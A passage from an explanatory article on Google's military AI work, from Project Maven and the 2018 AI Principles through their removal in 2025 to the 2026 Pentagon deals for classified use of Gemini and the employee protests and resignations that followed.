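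The second is also doubtful. The Americans could see the car and followed it for hours, but they wrongly concluded that the driver, an aid worker, was carrying explosives. Software that marked the car as a "vehicle" would not have corrected them. But the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the missile was fired, which nobody noticed in time. An algorithm might have spotted the child, as one had spotted the person in the bushes in Somalia. That is a reason to think Maven could have saved those lives, but not to be confident that it would have.

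A Google engineer who had opposed the contract was sceptical of this argument. "People always say it will save lives," she said. "And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks the complaint is easy to answer if taken literally, because AI can spot civilians and warning signs that people miss, but agrees that the overall effect of automating war on civilian deaths is unclear. More efficient targeting can lead commanders to order more strikes. If a system makes ten times as many strikes possible, each would have to be far safer for total civilian deaths to fall.

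Better image recognition does not prevent mistakes that have other causes. One of the targets on the first day of the Iran war was a girls' school on a site that had once been part of a naval base. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The technology historian Kevin Baker, quoted in The Verge, blamed both the people who had failed to update a database and a targeting system that was fast enough to make their failure lethal.

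Official figures do little to settle the matter. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, reported that the US military had admitted killing one civilian in an earlier set of strikes for which it used computer vision. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and believes this was the first time any military had acknowledged civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes.

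## What did the 2018 AI Principles forbid, and what replaced them?

Google's 2018 AI Principles ruled out four kinds of AI work, including weapons, but were worded loosely enough that people could disagree about whether Maven broke them. On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the list. In April 2026 it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

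### Four things Google would not build

Google began the document with seven objectives. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards, and Google should make it available for uses that fit these aims. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", the company then listed four things it would not design or deploy:

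1. Technology likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
2. Weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".
3. Technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
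4. Technology whose purpose goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. In her post the same day, Greene told customers that Google would not support "the use of AI for weaponized systems". She accepted that this meant passing up "certain types of government contracts", but didn't say which. That evening, Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that the pledge covered "many kinds" of weapons and surveillance, which is a fair summary because Google's list had so many qualifiers.

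### Did the rules bar Maven?

Google's object-detection software for Maven was not a weapon, so the weapons clause would have forbidden it only if its "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone else do it. In Maven's founding memo, Robert Work gave the purpose as processing intelligence, and Greene wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". The clause would have allowed the software for those purposes, but probably not for the targeting that, by Manson's account, Cukor had in mind from the start.

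The word "implementation" could also cover software that engineers designed for analysis and the military later used for strikes, but the software would still have to "directly" facilitate injury. Google did not define "directly". It could say its contribution was indirect, because an analyst has to check the mark on the screen and a commander has to decide to fire. A critic could reply that finding a target directly helps the military strike it.

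Maven plainly used information for surveillance, so whether the third clause ruled it out depends on what counts as an internationally accepted norm. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who helped write the academics' open letter, pointed out that countries dispute the norms on espionage and even on drone surveillance. In Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, he said Maven raised many issues that should have led Google to reject it, "depending on how one interprets this qualification". His objection is strong, because a rule that forbids only what everybody already condemns will rarely stop a contract with a powerful government.

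The best case against Maven in the text is in the less famous seventh objective, where Google promised to consider how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. Both factors counted against Maven, since Google's engineers were adapting their software for a military user. But a reviewer only had to weigh these factors, and one who thought the project would save lives could still have approved it.

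Google's statements about whether Maven fit the principles seemed to conflict. Greene wrote that the company would finish the contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles", which implies that at least some Maven work was acceptable. A Google representative told The Verge that the company would probably not have got involved if the principles had existed earlier, because the project was too close for comfort. Both can be true if Google thought the principles permitted Maven but no longer wanted to take on work so close to what they prohibited.

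### Which came first, the principles or the protest?

Google later said it began developing the principles before the Maven contract. Tracy Frey, a director in Google's Cloud AI business, wrote in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020) that "We began developing our AI Principles mid-2017". This roughly matches Greene's 2018 post, where she wrote that Google saw the need for principles "at the start of considering the contract".

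Both accounts come from Google after the protest, and neither includes a draft that outsiders could check. They are still plausible, because Greene's apology to staff in April 2018 for signing before there were guidelines would fit a slow start in 2017 and a hurried finish. But Google could have started work in 2017 and decided to exclude weapons later. Employees had demanded a policy against "warfare technology" two months before the principles came out, and they probably at least made such a clause much harder to leave out.

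An early start on the principles is also a weak defence of the Maven contract, because it would mean that Google knew it needed rules and had begun writing them, but signed the contract that most needed them before they were finished.

### JEDI and the deal reviews

The first big public test of the AI Principles was the JEDI contract. Google dropped out in October 2018, and one of its two stated reasons was doubt about whether the work would fit the principles. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned from DeepMind, credits the principles with the withdrawal. They may have contributed, but Google was already short of security approvals, and if it expected to lose the contract, it gave up little by citing its ethics.

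Google's later actions suggest that the principles were not the main obstacle. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and decided to divide the work among several suppliers. By that November Google was pursuing the replacement contract, and a year later it won a place on it alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, while all four exclusions were still in force.

Google Cloud staff reviewed new AI products and, separately, early-stage deals that involved building custom AI for a client. Google had called the principles "concrete standards" in 2018, but two years later Frey wrote that they "rarely give us direct answers", and that reviewers had instead built up a kind of "case law" from earlier decisions. Frey also warned other companies that no ethics checklist could work, because the right answer depended on the technology, the data and the use. Judging case by case is sensible, but Google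 kept many of its decisions confidential, so outsiders could not see how the case law was developing.

The focus on custom work also helps explain how Google could refuse to build AI for Maven and then rent out computers for it in 2019. Some staff were not convinced by that kind of distinction. According to TIME, nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations, which they believed violated its own AI rules. Armed forces were getting DeepMind's models through Google Cloud, including under Project Nimbus, a contract with Israel.

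### What changed on 4 February 2025

Google announced the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. Three broad tenets replaced the seven objectives: "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". Google also removed the heading "AI applications we will not pursue".

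The clauses on weapons and surveillance disappeared with it, but parts of the other two survived. Google still said its work would stay consistent with international law and human rights, and that it would assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It also kept the distinction between bespoke work and general-purpose technology. Google can now weigh a weapon's benefits against its risks, as it would for anything else, whereas the 2018 text forbade weapons however great their expected benefits.

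Hassabis and Manyika said Google updated the principles because AI had grown from a niche research topic into something billions of people used, and because governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

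None of this explains why Google had to remove the two clauses. In Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), AFP noted that the post did not mention the old promises and that the change came weeks after Sundar Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but there is no public evidence that the new administration asked for the change.

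Hassabis went further in an Axios interview, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying that capable models were now widely available, including Chinese and open-source ones, and that "Western democratic values are under threat". His example of how Google could help was defence against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. But the 2018 principles explicitly allowed cybersecurity work for the military and did not rule out defence against biological attacks. The wide availability of models is a better argument, because Google's refusal denies a military much less if it can buy something similar elsewhere, although the military then also needs Google less.

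Senator Ed Markey and human rights groups objected to the change. Human Rights Watch argued that it showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. That narrow point is hard to dispute, since Google had undone its best-known ethical commitment with a blog post.

### Gemini on the Pentagon's networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*), the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

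That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini models. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by the following June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the platform only at the end of August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

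Google's leaders no longer played down this kind of work. At a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, a vice president, said the company was "leaning more" into national security, TechSpot reported. Hassabis said he was comfortable with that.

Google took the larger step on 27 April 2026, when it amended its existing contract to make Gemini available on classified networks. By then the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including Google, and added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The other six in the initial group were Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes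 xAI. The Pentagon said the models would help "augment warfighter decision-making", as quoted in the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

Google's contract reportedly states that nobody should use its AI for mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. These details come from a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, and Reuters could not verify them.

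If the wording is accurate, it restricts very little. Critics cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) say such language is not legally binding. The wording also leaves it unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight" applies only to weapons or also to mass surveillance. If it applies to both, mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight would be acceptable. The clause counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons, so it apparently allows Google's AI to help choose targets if a person oversees it.

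A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Kent Walker told staff much the same in a memo the day after the deal, adding that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its earliest days. Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* noted that the memo did not explain how anyone would check compliance on a classified network.

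Google still turned some work down. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. So the reviewers could stop a project that was obviously about weapons, but, as Turner pointed out, they would find it much harder to object to a use of Gemini they never heard about.

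### The protest of 2026

Turner had spent months trying to prevent the April deal. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Google could ignore 100 departing engineers but would listen to a few people it could not replace. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight body, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a verdict.

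More than 600 employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, and Google signed the agreement hours after the letter appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner heard the news in a group chat late that night and left on 9 June.

Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* is particularly critical of Hassabis, quoting him as saying after the 2025 revision that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner's complaint is fair, because Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Hassabis made a more defensible claim to Axios, that Google's "values" and "intent" were the same. A company can keep its values and drop a rule, but employees who had relied on the rule still lost it.

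Other resignations followed. A Google director left in June, making the accusation quoted in the headline of Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Dean left by early August. Turner welcomed the news but acknowledged that no public information tied his departure to the Pentagon. In October Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, resigned because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work.

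Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned the same month over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google's classified deal became public, taking sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

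Google replied that it followed "a consistent process" for reviewing public-sector contracts, including checks against its AI Principles, and that it had safe channels for employees to raise concerns. But Liguori said that people feared retaliation and that her contract, in principle, barred her for life from criticising Google. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces both accounts from a BBC report.

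Some staff tried to organise more formally, and in May two unions asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's UK employees. The bid would cover around 1,000 people. Google told Fortune (2026) that the request was at an early stage and that there had been no vote to unionise.

The 2026 protest drew far fewer signatures than the one over Maven. TechSpot puts the 2018 petition at more than 4,600 names, over seven times as many as the 2026 letter, even though Google has more than doubled in size since then. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Maven petition circulated for weeks after the contract became public, while the 2026 letter came out on the day Google signed. The 2018 protest led Google to give up a follow-on contract and publish a rule against weapons, while the 2026 protest won neither a withdrawal nor, as far as anyone outside can tell, any binding limit.

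The earlier protest still had some effect on the Pentagon. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and worried that it "could bow out again". Google had not done so by December. It may now find it easier to replace employees who object than it did in 2018. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many of those who had joined for the company's original mission could leave, but that there was "a pipeline of people" early in their careers who could replace them.
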